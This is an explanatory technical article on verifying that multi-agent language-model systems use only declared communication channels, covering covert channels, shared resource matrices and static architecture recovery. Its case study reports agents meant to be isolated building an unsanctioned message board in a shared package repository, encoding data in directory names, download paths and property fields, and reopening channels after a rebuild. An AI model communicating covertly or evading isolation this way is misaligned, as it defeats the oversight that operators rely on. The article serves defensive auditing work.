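# Checking whether a deployed multi-agent system communicates only through its declared channels

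## What the claim says and what would make it false

A multi-agent system is software in which several programs, each built around a language model, divide a task and pass results to one another. The people who design such a system usually decide who may send information to whom. For example, they may want a reviewer to judge a text without the author's notes, or want one customer's data to stay with the agent that serves that customer. The system may not keep to this plan once it is in use. This has been a pressing concern since 2026, when agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated communicated through a package repository (a store from which programs download software components). An engineer can check a system with two techniques that are decades older than language-model agents: architecture recovery, which reconstructs the connections from the system itself, and conformance checking,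 which compares them with the plan.

### Agents, and where their design is written down

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action, such as calling a tool or sending a message. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web search, a database query or a command that sends e-mail. The program runs in a loop: the model reads the text so far and names an action, then the program carries out the action and adds the result to the text. Many agents also have memory, which keeps conversation history, retrieved documents or summaries from one step to the next. Several agents may share one memory.

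Rather than write all this from scratch, developers usually use an orchestration framework, a library that supplies the parts and controls which agent runs when. In LangGraph, the developer defines a graph of steps and connections. In CrewAI, the developer defines a crew of agents with tasks and rules for delegation. The OpenAI Agents SDK provides "handoffs", which let one agent transfer execution to another.

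*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces its analysis of agent source code with a short program in which one connection is easy to miss. One agent searches the web, another sends e-mail, and one line of code permits a handoff from the first to the second. A different line attaches a session, kept in a database file, through which the two agents share memory. Someone who looked only for handoffs would miss the session, which is passed as an argument to a function call that does not name the e-mail agent.

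The design may sit in framework code, configuration files, access rules (which account may read which folder) or documents such as diagrams and specifications. These sources can conflict. A diagram may omit a session that the code attaches, or an access rule may open a folder to an agent when the diagram shows no such access. Someone has to decide which source is authoritative before any check can start. If the framework code is both the design and the thing under test, the check compares the code with itself and cannot fail.

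### As designed, as implemented, as running

The architecture as designed is the set of components and connections that the designers intended. The architecture as implemented is the set that the code and configuration set up. The architecture as running is the set present in the deployed system while it runs, with its actual accounts, stores and routes.

Marmsoler and Petrovska (2019), in *Detecting Architectural Erosion using Runtime Verification*, describe architectural erosion, in which changes to an implementation come to violate design decisions, as common in industry. Documentation also becomes outdated, which a project manager in *Software Architecture in Practice* (2023), a study of practitioners, attributed to developers forgetting to update it under deadline pressure. A mismatch alone therefore does not establish whether the code or the document is wrong. The same study found that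 automated conformance checking is rare.

The running system can also differ from the code, because agents choose their actions as they go. Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) point out in *MESA* that a configured topology fixes only which communications are possible, while run-time routing and the task determine which messages matter to the result. Their method ranks connections by the harm that a corrupted message on them could do. It computes the scores on an "activated" graph, which keeps an edge only if some agent consumes its message before the workflow produces its outcome. Here the running system has fewer connections than its configuration, but it can also have more. For example, an administrator who mounts the same disk for two agents connects them without changing any agent code.

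### The example system and the claim

A small system will serve as the test case throughout. It has four agents. The Planner breaks a question into parts, the Researcher gathers material, the Writer drafts an answer, and the Checker judges the draft and reports to the Planner. The design permits five connections:

- Planner→Researcher
- Planner→Writer
- Researcher→Writer
- Writer→Checker
- Checker→Planner

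Four agents allow twelve directed connections, so the design leaves out seven. It deliberately omits one of these, Researcher→Checker, because the Checker must judge drafts without seeing the Researcher's notes. Yet both agents use the same document cache, which keeps copies of documents to avoid fetching them twice.

A channel is any means by which one agent's activity can change what another agent receives. Recent work on agent systems mostly defines the term, or the edge that represents it, more narrowly. Li and colleagues count directed edges along which one agent sends messages to another. *Illusion* (2026), on hiding a system's structure from attackers, has an edge wherever one agent can receive another's messages. It also assumes a graph without cycles, but the example contains a cycle because work returns to the Planner. Defining channels by messages is too narrow here because it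 would exclude the cache, which sends no messages.

A declared channel is a directed connection between two agents that the design permits. The declared graph has the agents as nodes and the declared channels as directed edges. The recovered graph has the agents and the channels between them as someone has reconstructed them from code, configuration or observation. In both, an edge stands for a channel with no third agent in between. Write D for the set of declared edges and R for the set of recovered ones. The claim that the system communicates only through its declared channels is then

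R ⊆ D

or in words, every edge of the recovered graph is also in the declared graph. A single edge in R that is missing from D makes this false.

An unused declared edge does not make the claim false. If the Checker approves every draft for a month and never reports back, Checker→Planner may be missing from R while it remains in D, but R is still contained in D. Claiming that the two sets are equal would be stronger, because it would also require every permitted connection to exist. Whoever maintains the system may want to know whether they all do, but this doesn't affect whether anything flows where it should not.

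The comparison assumes that both graphs refer to the same agents. *Live Architecture Models for Cloud-Native Architecture-as-Code* (2026), which applies conformance checking to programs running on a cluster of machines, lists three ingredients of such a check: the intended architecture, a set of facts about the implementation, and a mapping between them. In the example, the mapping must specify which running process, account or session counts as "the Checker". An error in the mapping can hide an undeclared edge or show one that doesn't exist.

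### Communication integrity

Software engineers have called this property communication integrity since the 1990s. *Three Concepts of System Architecture* (Luckham, Vera and Meldal, 1995) defines it as the requirement that components interact only as the architecture specifies. It is one of three conditions the paper sets for a system to conform to an architecture. The other two are decomposition, which requires one module in the system for each interface in the architecture, and interface conformance, which requires each module to behave as its interface specifies. *Architectural Reasoning in ArchJava* (Aldrich, Chambers and Notkin, 2002) credits the three conditions to *An event-based architecture definition language* (Luckham and Vera, 1995), and adds one word to communication integrity, so that a component may communicate *directly* only with the components to which the architecture connects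 it.

The property is useful when someone wants to reason from the diagram instead of reading all the code. Luckham and colleagues give the example of a compiler whose code generator calls a start-up function in the parser. If an engineer replaces the code generator with another that offers the same services, the call may disappear and the parser may fail, because the list of services doesn't include that call. If the architecture contains every connection, the engineer can foresee the problem from the architecture alone. Inferring from the diagram that "the Checker has not seen the notes" likewise depends on the assumption that the diagram leaves no connection out.

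The two groups differ on how much counts as communication. Luckham and colleagues divide shared modules by whether they keep state. Components may share an arithmetic library without the architecture showing it, because no use of the library affects any later use. A file system is a "communication module" because one component can write what another reads, so the architecture must show it and its connections to every component that shares it. They admit that this clutters the diagram, but they welcome that because it makes designers face the complexity early. The example system already breaks this rule if the Researcher can put notes in the cache and the Checker can fetch them, since the cache then belongs in the design. Wang and colleagues draw such a flow as a path from agent to store to agent. In a graph whose only nodes are agents, that path becomes the undeclared edge Researcher→Checker.

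Aldrich and colleagues took the narrower view in ArchJava, an extension of the Java programming language. Its type system guarantees that calls between components follow declared connections, but they left data sharing unrestricted because the known ways of controlling it constrain programmers too much. They acknowledge that components can still communicate through shared data outside the architecture. That trade-off is reasonable for understanding a program's control flow, but it would be a poor one for the example, because the four agents could pass the compiler's test while the Checker read the Researcher's notes from the cache. A claim that a system has communication integrity therefore needs to list the mechanisms it covers.

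### What a recovered graph can prove

A tool that finds no channels recovers an empty graph, which satisfies R ⊆ D for every system, so a passing result is only as reliable as the method used to recover R. Luckham and colleagues note that communication integrity can be checked in many cases but that no general algorithm can check it in all of them, so better engineering can't remove the problem entirely. Whoever recovers a graph has to accept an approximation and know whether it tends to miss real channels or include false ones.

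Let T be the set of real edges in the deployed system. A pair of agents is a real edge if, in some possible run, the first agent's activity changes what the second receives. A recovered graph R is an over-approximation if it contains every real edge, though it may also contain edges that never occur (T ⊆ R). It is an under-approximation if it contains only real edges, though it may miss some (R ⊆ T).

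Let T be the edges that actually occur, R the recovered edges, and D the declared edges. If R is an over-approximation of T, a passing check proves that the system has no undeclared channel, because T ⊆ R and R ⊆ D imply T ⊆ D. If R is an under-approximation, a passing check does not prove this, because the recovery may have missed an edge outside D. A failed check refutes the claim if R is an under-approximation, because every edge in R is real. If R is an over-approximation, the undeclared edge may be one that never occurs.

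| | Every recovered edge is declared | Some recovered edge is undeclared |
|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation | No undeclared channel exists | A suspect that needs confirmation |
| Under-approximation | Nothing follows about missed edges | An undeclared channel exists |

Code analysis tends to produce the case in the first row. Wang and colleagues deliberately over-approximate: nobody can tell from the source whether a model will choose to search, hand over or send the e-mail, so their graph includes whatever the program's structure permits. In the example, this kind of analysis might report Researcher→Checker because both agents hold a reference to the cache, although the deployment gives each its own copy. A record of actual runs tends to produce the case in the second row. Even if the Checker never opened the notes in a thousand runs, it might do so in the next one. The observed edges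 can also take work to establish, because frameworks log in different formats and, according to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), may not explicitly record who communicates with whom.

An analysis of agent code over-approximates only the flows that its rules model, and those rules don't cover the administrator's shared disk. Many recovered graphs will be neither over- nor under-approximations, because they will contain some false edges and lack some real ones. With such a graph, a pass proves nothing and a failure still needs confirmation.

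### Three hard cases

Suppose the Researcher finds that a medical trial enrolled 212 patients, the Writer puts the figure in the draft, and the Checker reads the draft. Information has travelled from the Researcher to the Checker, though the design has no edge from one to the other. The claim is still true because each step used a declared channel. The word "directly" in Aldrich and colleagues' wording allows for this. Their formal definition makes a similar distinction. A call that passes through ordinary objects still belongs to the component that started it, but a call made by another component belongs to that component.

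The example also shows why the claim has to count an undeclared direct connection as a violation, but not a relay over declared edges. The declared edges include the loop Planner→Researcher→Writer→Checker→Planner, so information can get from any agent to any other by permitted steps. If a permitted route were enough to justify a direct connection, all twelve edges would be legitimate and no finding could falsify the claim. If every relay needed its own edge, normal operation would violate the claim. The claim can therefore be true even when the Checker has lost its independence, for instance because the Writer pastes the notes whole into the draft. Only a stronger property such as noninterference would rule that out. Under noninterference, changing one agent's private input never changes what another agent can observe.

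Suppose an operator reads the Researcher's notes on one screen and pastes a paragraph into the Checker's instructions on another. The operator is a person and so not an agent in the sense defined above. The Researcher's activity has therefore changed what the Checker receives with no third agent in between, so the recovered graph gains the edge Researcher→Checker and the claim is false. The channel exists even if people are considered outside the system or the operator used judgement in choosing what to pass on, though those may be good reasons to permit it. The remedy is the one that Luckham and colleagues prescribe for a file system, which is to include the go-between in the architecture. If the operator is a node with declared edges from the Researcher and to the Checker, the paste becomes a relay like the Writer's.

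Recovery is the harder part of this case because the code contains nothing about the paste, and a framework's log may show only that a user typed some text. Even an analysis that captures every software channel does not over-approximate a system that includes its operators. Someone may well prefer the narrower claim that the software has no undeclared channel, provided they state it that way.

Finally, the Researcher and the Checker might each read the same encyclopaedia article. The graph gets no edge between them, because neither agent changes what the other receives. As with the arithmetic library, one use of the article doesn't affect the next. Their conclusions may still agree, even on an error that both took from the article, so someone who compared only their outputs might wrongly suspect contact.

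The answer changes if an agent can edit the page or comment on it, and it can change even if neither agent means to write anything. Suppose the Researcher opens the article on Tuesday and the shared cache keeps a copy. On Thursday the Checker requests the same article and gets Tuesday's text, although the page has since changed. The Researcher's visit has altered what the Checker reads, which is enough to meet the definition of a channel. This channel carries little information, and the designers may decide to declare and accept it, but it counts against the claim until they do.

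## Shared resources that act as channels

The document cache connects the Researcher to the Checker even though neither agent sends the other anything. Any resource that two agents share can connect them in this way if one agent can change an attribute of the resource and the other can detect the change. The attribute may be something people don't usually think of as data, such as a name, a size, a delay or an error message. Security researchers have worked on this problem since the early 1970s, when people began sharing computers with others whose programs they did not trust.

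### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program so that it cannot transmit information to any program except the one that called it. For example, a firm might run another company's tax software on its own payroll. The software needs the salaries, but the company that wrote it must not receive them.

The program could leak the salaries in obvious ways, such as writing them to a temporary file or sending them to another program. A less obvious leak requires only that the program be allowed to read a file. Some operating systems lock a file so that nobody can write to it while someone else is reading it. Suppose the tax software is allowed to read a file that the software's owner is allowed to write to. The software opens the file to send a 1 and leaves it closed to send a 0. The owner tries to open the same file for writing and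 learns the bit from whether the system refuses. Lampson describes the file as simulating a shared Boolean variable (one that is either true or false), which one program sets and the other tests. By repeating this at agreed times, the software can send every salary without changing the file's contents.

The software could also vary how much it computes relative to how much it reads and writes, or how often it makes the machine move data between memory and disk. Another program could observe the resulting change in the machine's performance. Lampson thought there were finitely many such channels but doubted that anyone could rigorously identify all of them in even a moderately complex system.

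His examples rely on a program written to leak information, but a channel can exist without anyone having designed it. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, which deals with systems that hold data at several levels of secrecy, describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of trusted software functioning properly. The lock in the example works as it should, so an engineer who searches the code for faults will not find the channel.

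### Storage channels and timing channels

In a storage channel, the sender changes a stored value and the receiver reads it or sees an effect of it, such as a refusal. A timing channel, as Shmatikov describes it in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, carries information by when something happens rather than what happens. He uses "covert" only for mechanisms not intended to transmit information and lists storage channels separately, but many later writers call both storage and timing channels covert.

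The example cache can contain both a storage channel and a timing channel. If the Checker receives Tuesday's text on Thursday because the Researcher opened the article on Tuesday, that is a storage channel. If the article has not changed, the Checker receives the same text whether or not it was cached, but a cached copy might arrive in 5 milliseconds and a fresh one in 300. The Checker can tell from the delay whether the Researcher has already read the article. An engineer who compared only the texts would miss this timing channel.

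Some channels are hard to classify as either storage or timing channels. Suppose one program leaves the arm of a disk drive near one edge of the disk, and a second program requests data from both edges and watches which arrives first. The arm's position is a stored value, but the second program observes it only through the order in which the data arrives. Both kinds meet the definition of a channel, so the claim R ⊆ D covers both. A log of values can reveal a storage channel, but an engineer also has to record sufficiently precise times to detect a timing channel.

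### The shared resource matrix

*Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) gives a systematic way to look for these channels at any stage of a system's life. Kemmerer demonstrated it on one system described in English, in a formal specification and in program code. A US government guide to covert channels, one of *The Rainbow Books*, includes the method in its chapter on identifying them.

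The analyst starts by listing the attributes of each shared resource. These become the rows of a table, and the operations that programs can perform become its columns. An R in a cell means that the operation gives information about the attribute under some circumstances. An M means that the operation modifies the attribute under some circumstances. The small table below, for the attributes of a file, is adapted from *Detecting Covert Channels*, a set of lecture slides:

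| Attribute | Read | Write | Delete | Create |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the file exists | R | | M | M |
| Its size in bytes | R | M | M | M |
| Its security classification | R | | M | M |

A row with both an M and an R is a candidate channel. If one program can perform an operation marked M and another can perform one marked R, the first may be able to signal to the second. For example, the sender can signal through file size by writing ten bytes for a 0 and twenty for a 1. According to the slides, something must also start both programs and order their accesses so that the receiver reads the resource after the sender has changed it.

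The table is right only for a system that reports no error when a program tries to create a file whose name is taken. Many systems do report an error, which reveals that the file exists. On those systems, "Create" would need an R as well as an M in the top row.

The last step combines the marks, because information can pass through an attribute that neither party accesses directly. Suppose engineers divide the example cache so that the Checker can no longer open or list the Researcher's documents. The two halves still share disk space, and when space runs short, a clean-up routine deletes the oldest document, whichever agent stored it.

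| Attribute | Researcher fetches | Clean-up runs | Checker looks up its own document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free space | M | R, M | |
| Presence of the Checker's document | | M | R |

After the division, neither row has both an M for the Researcher and an R for the Checker, but the table does not yet include indirect reads. The clean-up routine reads the free space and deletes documents accordingly, so an agent that sees a document has gone learns something about the free space. If an operation reads attribute A and modifies attribute B, the analyst therefore adds an R for A to every operation that reads B, and repeats this until no new marks appear. Here the Checker's empty cell gains an R in the top row, which already has the Researcher's M. Researcher→Checker is a candidate again, because the Researcher can signal by filling the cache or leaving it half empty.

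Because the marks show what can happen "under some circumstances", the matrix tends to list more possible channels than really exist, and someone has to confirm each one. But it covers only the attributes and operations in the table. If the analyst forgot an attribute, combining entries won't add it, so the matrix can miss channels that use that attribute.

Kemmerer presents the method for both storage and timing channels, but the lecture slides restrict it to storage channels. An analyst can add "response time" as a row and mark which operations slow down which others, but only if they already suspect the delay, and the marks don't show whether the delay is large enough to measure. The matrix is therefore much more useful for stored attributes.

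### OpenAI's package repository

In 2026 OpenAI ran training and tests in which each agent worked on a separate task in its own container, an environment that isolates a program from others on the same machines. OpenAI did not intend the agents to communicate, so the declared graph had no edges between them. The agents needed software packages, but OpenAI did not want containers to contact public sources directly, so it ran an internal package repository, JFrog Artifactory, which supplied packages and kept copies. Many agents used the same login for the repository.

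On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on what followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published another account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had spent six days at OpenAI for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and examined the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 July or later. The dates given for earlier events rely almost entirely on OpenAI's word.

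According to OpenAI, the earliest confirmed file that an agent wrote to the repository dates from 20 April. The first message came on 12 May, when an agent in a training run lacked a protein database file it needed for its task. It left a note in the repository: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found such notes and began adding their own. They exploited no vulnerability, because the shared login already let them write files and read each other's.

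Staff saw the board several times before they shut it down. Around 26 May, an internal team observed an agent using it. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network entry points to find ones that respond. Responders traced the activity to agents using the repository as an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

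Late on 4 July, the volume of agent activity made the repository unavailable. Responders took it offline on 5 July and brought a rebuilt one into service early on 6 July. They stopped giving new workloads the shared login and restricted the kinds of request that agents could make. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders of the incident response did not yet know about the board or its significance. The rebuild erased the old notes, but its purpose was to deal with a break-in to the repository rather than to close the channel.

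Tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were communicating again, now through directory names. The permission an agent needed to install packages also let it create directories in the repository's cache, and other agents could list the directories there. Agents began the names of their message directories with "zz". Wijk and colleagues believe they did this because the usual tool for listing the cache sorted entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put the messages first. To send a file, an agent cut it into pieces and created hundreds or thousands of directories, each with one piece in its name.

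OpenAI lists the first confirmed directory write at 16:01 UTC on 8 July. Wijk and colleagues put the main board's first message at about 23:00, seven hours after the agent that sent it discovered that it could create directories. The two accounts are consistent if OpenAI's entry refers to that agent's first test.

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files, and after six hours 76 agents had posted 1,953. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. On 19 July a tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts associated with the repository, and on 20 July responders disabled 311 sections of it that agents had used for messages. OpenAI later removed the repository from that research environment.

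By then the channel had existed for almost ten weeks and some staff had known about it for almost eight, so finding it was evidently not the main difficulty. The alerts concerned a port sweep, an outage and odd account activity. OpenAI describes no alert that fired because one supposedly isolated agent had reached another. If there had been an explicit declared graph, the observation of 26 May would already have counted as a violation, whatever else the agents were doing, though someone would still have had to act on it.

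The board's use also depended on the tasks. The July tests drew on a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, about four times their share of the full set. This figure counts each task once, however often agents mentioned it, so the share of messages about unsolved tasks is unknown. Participation also tended to rise with the amount of reasoning that OpenAI allowed an agent. A trial run on short, solvable tasks might have recorded hardly any messages, even though the channel would have been just as open.

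### The repository, attribute by attribute

The two accounts give enough detail to fill in a matrix for the repository:

| Attribute | Request a package or page | Write a file | Create a directory | List the cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File contents | R | M | | |
| Directory names | | | M | R |
| Paths of past downloads | M | | | R |
| Availability | R, M | R, M | R, M | R, M |

Agents left the notes in file contents in May and sent most of their traffic through directory names in July. Past downloads are easier to overlook as a channel. The repository kept copies of what agents fetched and did not separate one user's activity from another's, so, as Wijk and colleagues explain, agents could see that others were installing packages before anyone had tried to communicate.

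Agents then deliberately used the cache to communicate. An agent could request discussion pages with made-up names from a software-hosting site, and those names would appear in the cache, where other agents could read them. A board of this kind was active about five hours before the main one. A request is supposed to only read, but here it also modifies the cache, so it gets an M. Lampson's file lock similarly lets a program with read-only access send information.

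The outage of 4 July shows that agents could alter the repository's availability, and any agent that tried to install a package during the outage could have detected it. Neither account reports that agents used availability as a signal. Availability still belongs in the matrix, because M and R entries record what an operation can do.

These four rows are incomplete. Cache entries also have "property" fields, which hold labels. One transcript from 26 June describes agents using these fields as a bulletin board, and Wijk and colleagues found agents communicating through them in the July transcripts too. An analyst who listed only files, directories, downloads and availability would have missed this channel.

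A check that treats the repository as a single unit finds nothing wrong. Suppose an engineer draws a graph with only agents as nodes and recovers its edges from network connections. Every connection runs between an agent and the repository, so the graph has no edges and the claim passes.

Adding the repository as a node, as Luckham and colleagues require for a file system, does not solve the problem. Agents have to send requests to the repository and receive packages from it, so the design must declare edges in both directions. A message from one agent to another through the repository then travels along two declared edges. It counts as a relay, like a figure that reaches the Checker through the Writer's draft, and the claim passes again.

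The check becomes informative when the design states who may alter and who may sense each attribute. For this repository, the design might let operators alter file contents and agents read them, but forbid agents from altering anything another agent can sense. Any row in which one agent has an M and another has an R is then an undeclared edge from the first to the second. If every agent can both alter and sense an attribute, that one attribute connects every pair in both directions, which for 1,200 agents makes 1,200 × 1,199 = 1,438,800 edges.

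The table also shows why removing one attribute is not enough. If operators forbid agents to write files, agents can still communicate through directory names. If operators also forbid creating directories, agents can still use the paths of past downloads. If operators disable listing, an agent may still request a particular page and judge from the delay whether someone else has fetched it, which turns a storage channel into a slower timing channel. Giving each agent its own repository removes all four channels in the table, though the agents may still share a network and a processor.

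The events of July fit this reasoning. Within three days of a rebuild that wiped the notes and withdrew the shared login, agents had a new and busier board. This is imperfect evidence about what happens when an attribute is removed, since nobody at OpenAI was trying to stop the messages. The spread of traffic in July is better evidence. Wijk and colleagues report OpenAI's estimate that one section of the cache held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through the repository in that period. The rest used other sections or attributes, and agents also exchanged some files through outside services. Blocking only the main board would have left several channels that agents were already using.

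### Capacity, and who can use the channel

By this standard, every shared machine is full of channels. A developer of Multics, an operating system begun in the 1960s, writes on the history site Multicians that any dynamically shared resource is a channel, because one process can see a different result, or wait longer, depending on what another has done. If so, any two agents on one server have an edge in each direction, and R ⊆ D is false for almost every deployable system, which makes the check useless. Engineers can't simply close every channel either. The developer recalls that closing just one would have required extra bookkeeping in the system's memory management.

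The objection is correct about existence, but channels differ enormously in how much they can carry. The capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably, in bits per second. If the tax software in Lampson's example can set the file lock ten times a second and the owner can test it each time without error, the capacity is 10 bits per second. Errors reduce this. If each test gives the wrong answer with probability p, independently of the others, the capacity per test is

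C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With one wrong answer in ten, H(0.1) is about 0.47, so each test carries 0.53 bits and the channel carries about 5.3 bits per second. The capacity falls to zero only at p = 0.5, when the answer is no better than a coin toss. Adding a little noise therefore slows the channel but does not close it, and suitable coding can recover the message. A colleague's remark in the Multicians recollection that noise is irrelevant to the bandwidth is too strong.

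Figures from Wijk and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much data agents sent through the repository. Between 7 and 13 July, agents posted 972,978 entries that were pieces of files. The two pieces printed in their account each carry about 180 characters from an alphabet of 64, or six bits per character. If those are typical, the pieces held about a billion bits in total. Spread over the five days from the board's first message to the end of 13 July, that is about 2,400 bits per second, similar to a telephone modem of the 1980s. The repository's capacity must have been higher, since this estimate covers only what agents happened to send.

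An early measurement of traffic would have badly underestimated the board's capacity. The board carried 1,188 messages in its first three hours, which is less than 200 bits per second even if each message had 200 eight-bit characters. Agents didn't start splitting files into pieces until the next morning. The board had not changed, but the agents had found a better way to encode data. An estimate of capacity based on observed traffic therefore depends on how skilled the sender was.

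A low rate may also be enough. The first message on the main board was a 47-character request for ideas about one task. At eight bits per character, a channel of one bit per second could carry it in a little over six minutes, and many of these agents ran for days. In the example system, a single bit could tell the Checker to approve a draft. No threshold in bits per second is safe for every system, because the acceptable rate depends on how short the damaging message is and how long the agents run.

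Which agents can read from and write to a channel matters as much as its rate. A timing channel through processor load connects only agents on the same machine, and the receiver has to measure while the sender acts. A directory name stays in the cache for the receiver to list later, so the repository largely met the sequencing requirement in the lecture slides. It was also open to the tens of thousands of agents launched in the July tests.

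Unlike the tax software and its owner, agents built on language models can communicate without agreeing on a code beforehand. The agents on the board wrote in abbreviated English. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents understand messages that seemed to contain too little context, perhaps because the agents ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. For such systems, it makes sense to examine lasting, readable attributes that many agents share before examining processor load.

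A system can then satisfy a claim that no undeclared channel above a stated capacity exists between these agents through these attributes. In the example, suppose the Checker looks up 20 articles for each draft and can distinguish only a fast reply from a slow one. It can then learn at most 20 bits per draft from the delays about what the Researcher has read. The designers might declare Researcher→Checker for delays alone, with that limit. They could hardly accept a channel through the stored notes, which can be pages long, so they would do better to give the Checker a separate cache.

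## Recovering the architecture from code and configuration

The matrix for the package repository relied on already knowing that many agents shared the repository. For most systems, an engineer first has to find out which agents exist and what they share, and can start with the source code and deployment configuration files. Static analysis means examining these without running the system. It is easy to repeat after every change, and it covers actions that the code permits but no agent has yet taken.

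### From files to a graph

Suppose the four agents of the example system are Python programs, and a deployment file starts each one in its own container. An analysis tool first parses the code and the deployment file. It turns the code into a syntax tree, which separates each function call into its name and its arguments. The deployment file needs less work because it is already a structured list. For example, a file for Docker Compose, a program that starts groups of containers, lists the containers, the networks they join and the disk folders they mount.

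The tool then identifies the components by searching the tree for expressions that create agents, tools and stores in the developer's framework, and it matches each agent to its container. Here it finds four agents and a function that uses a cache.

Next, the tool resolves references. The Planner's definition might permit handoffs to `r` and `w`, and the tool must trace these names back to the lines that created the Researcher and the Writer. Shared state needs the same tracing, often across several files. For instance, the Researcher and the Checker might both fetch documents through a function that takes the cache's location from a setting. The code shows how the agents use the cache, and the deployment file shows that both containers mount the same folder at that location. An engineer needs both files to conclude that the agents share a cache.

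The graph at this point still contains tools and stores, whereas the claim R ⊆ D is about agents only. The last step, lifting, replaces each path between two agents with a single edge, provided that no third agent lies on the path:

R = {(a, b) : there is a path a → x₁ → … → xₖ → b in which no xᵢ is an agent}

A direct message is the case k = 0. The path Researcher → cache → Checker becomes the edge Researcher→Checker. If both agents store and read documents in the cache, the analysis also yields Checker→Researcher, so R has the five declared edges and two undeclared ones. The condition on third agents keeps relays from counting as edges. Lifting a path through a tool that keeps no state, such as a calculator, would produce a false edge.

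### How accurate recovery is for microservices

Agents in separate containers resemble microservices, small programs that each do one job for a larger application and communicate over a network. Schneider, Bakhtin and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Static Analysis Architecture Recovery Tools for Microservice Applications*, measured how well existing tools recover the architecture of such applications. They found 13 tools and compared nine of them on 17 open-source Java applications for which people had drawn and checked diagrams by hand. The diagrams contain 182 components and 385 connections in total.

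Precision is the share of reported items that are real, and recall is the share of real items that the tool reports. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high. Components were the easier part: the best tool, Code2DFD, reached an F1 of 0.98. Connections, which matter more for checking channels, gave these results for the three tools that found a substantial number:

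| Tool or combination | Real connections found | False connections | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Graph Generator | 279 of 324 | 432 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Code2DFD | 320 of 385 | 27 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| MicroDepGraph | 124 of 245 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Attack Graph Generator or Code2DFD | 373 of 385 | 412 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Attack Graph Generator and Code2DFD | 279 of 385 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
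| Code2DFD or MicroDepGraph | 331 of 385 | 29 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The totals differ because some tools could not analyse every application. "Or" accepts a connection if either tool reports it, and "and" only if both do. One of the false-connection counts must be wrong, since a union of two tools' results cannot contain fewer false connections (412) than one tool's results alone (432). The precision of that union is therefore at most 0.46.

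Over components, connections and endpoints (the addresses where a service accepts requests) together, Code2DFD had the best F1 of any single tool (0.86), MicroDepGraph had the best precision (0.99), and Attack Graph Generator had the best recall (0.86). Combining four tools raised the F1 to 0.91. Two of the study's authors wrote Code2DFD, and some of the study's authors also built the set of diagrams, so the tool may do less well on applications that its authors had not studied.

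F1 is the wrong score to maximise for a conformance check. An engineer looking for undeclared channels would take the union of the two tools' results and accept hundreds of false connections, because a missed connection can hide a violation. Requiring both tools to agree is better for confirming a violation, since every connection they agreed on in these applications was real. Even the union missed 12 of the 385 connections, so it was not an over-approximation, and a passing check would not have ruled out violations among those 12.

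Three of the nine tools ran without reporting a failure but found no connections. Each would have passed every application it could analyse, whatever the design. The developers of one, ContextMap, told Schneider and colleagues that it recognises connections written in only two ways. Before trusting a pass, an engineer should therefore add a known undeclared connection to the code and check that the tool reports it.

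Reading deployment files is quick and precise but not enough on its own. In the same study, 65 components in the 17 applications did not appear in any deployment file, and only the tools that also analysed source code reached high recall.

### Why analyses of code miss edges

To resolve references in code, a tool usually needs a call graph, a record of which functions may call which others. Programming-language researchers call an analysis sound if it covers everything the program can do, so a sound analysis produces an over-approximation in the sense used here. Real call-graph tools are not sound, even for ordinary programs without a language model.

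One cause of missed calls is reflection, in which a program selects code by a name stored as text. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) gives an example in about a dozen lines of Java that stores the word "Target" in a variable, loads the class of that name and calls its `hello` function. A person can easily see what the program calls, but the analysis tool OPAL misses it because OPAL resolves the class name only when the program supplies it as a constant. Programs that load or generate code while running cause similar gaps, because the called function may not be in any file the tool reads.

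Rafieian and colleagues ran sets of Java programs and compared the calls that occurred with the static call graphs of three established tools, WALA, OPAL and Soot. They found 1,459 calls missing from the static graphs, but they kept only programs with at least one missing call, so this count doesn't show how often the tools miss calls. For 151 of the missing calls, a language-model agent proposed a cause that the researchers accepted only after three automatic tests agreed, and later confirmed by hand. The tools' maintainers accepted several of the causes as defects and fixed some. The WALA maintainers classified one cause, the handling of implicitly raised exceptions, as a deliberate trade-off.

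In another case, a program put an object into a map (a table that stores values under keys) and later took it out. WALA lost track of the object because the configuration under test did not model maps. Agent programs can easily have the same structure. If a developer keeps an agent's tools in a map and looks each one up by the name that the model outputs, the analysis has to handle both the map and a name that is not constant.

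Frameworks cause further gaps. The Android framework, for example, may call a function when a background task starts, even though the app's own code never calls it. Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024), in *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, ran 13 analysis tools on 1,000 Android apps and recorded which functions the apps executed. On average, the tools missed 61% of the executed functions, and even the best missed at least 40%. The tools with more precise call graphs missed more. The recorded runs executed only 8% of each app's functions on average, so these percentages may not hold for the rest of the code. Agent frameworks likewise call tool functions that the developer's own code may never call, so the finding is still relevant to agents.

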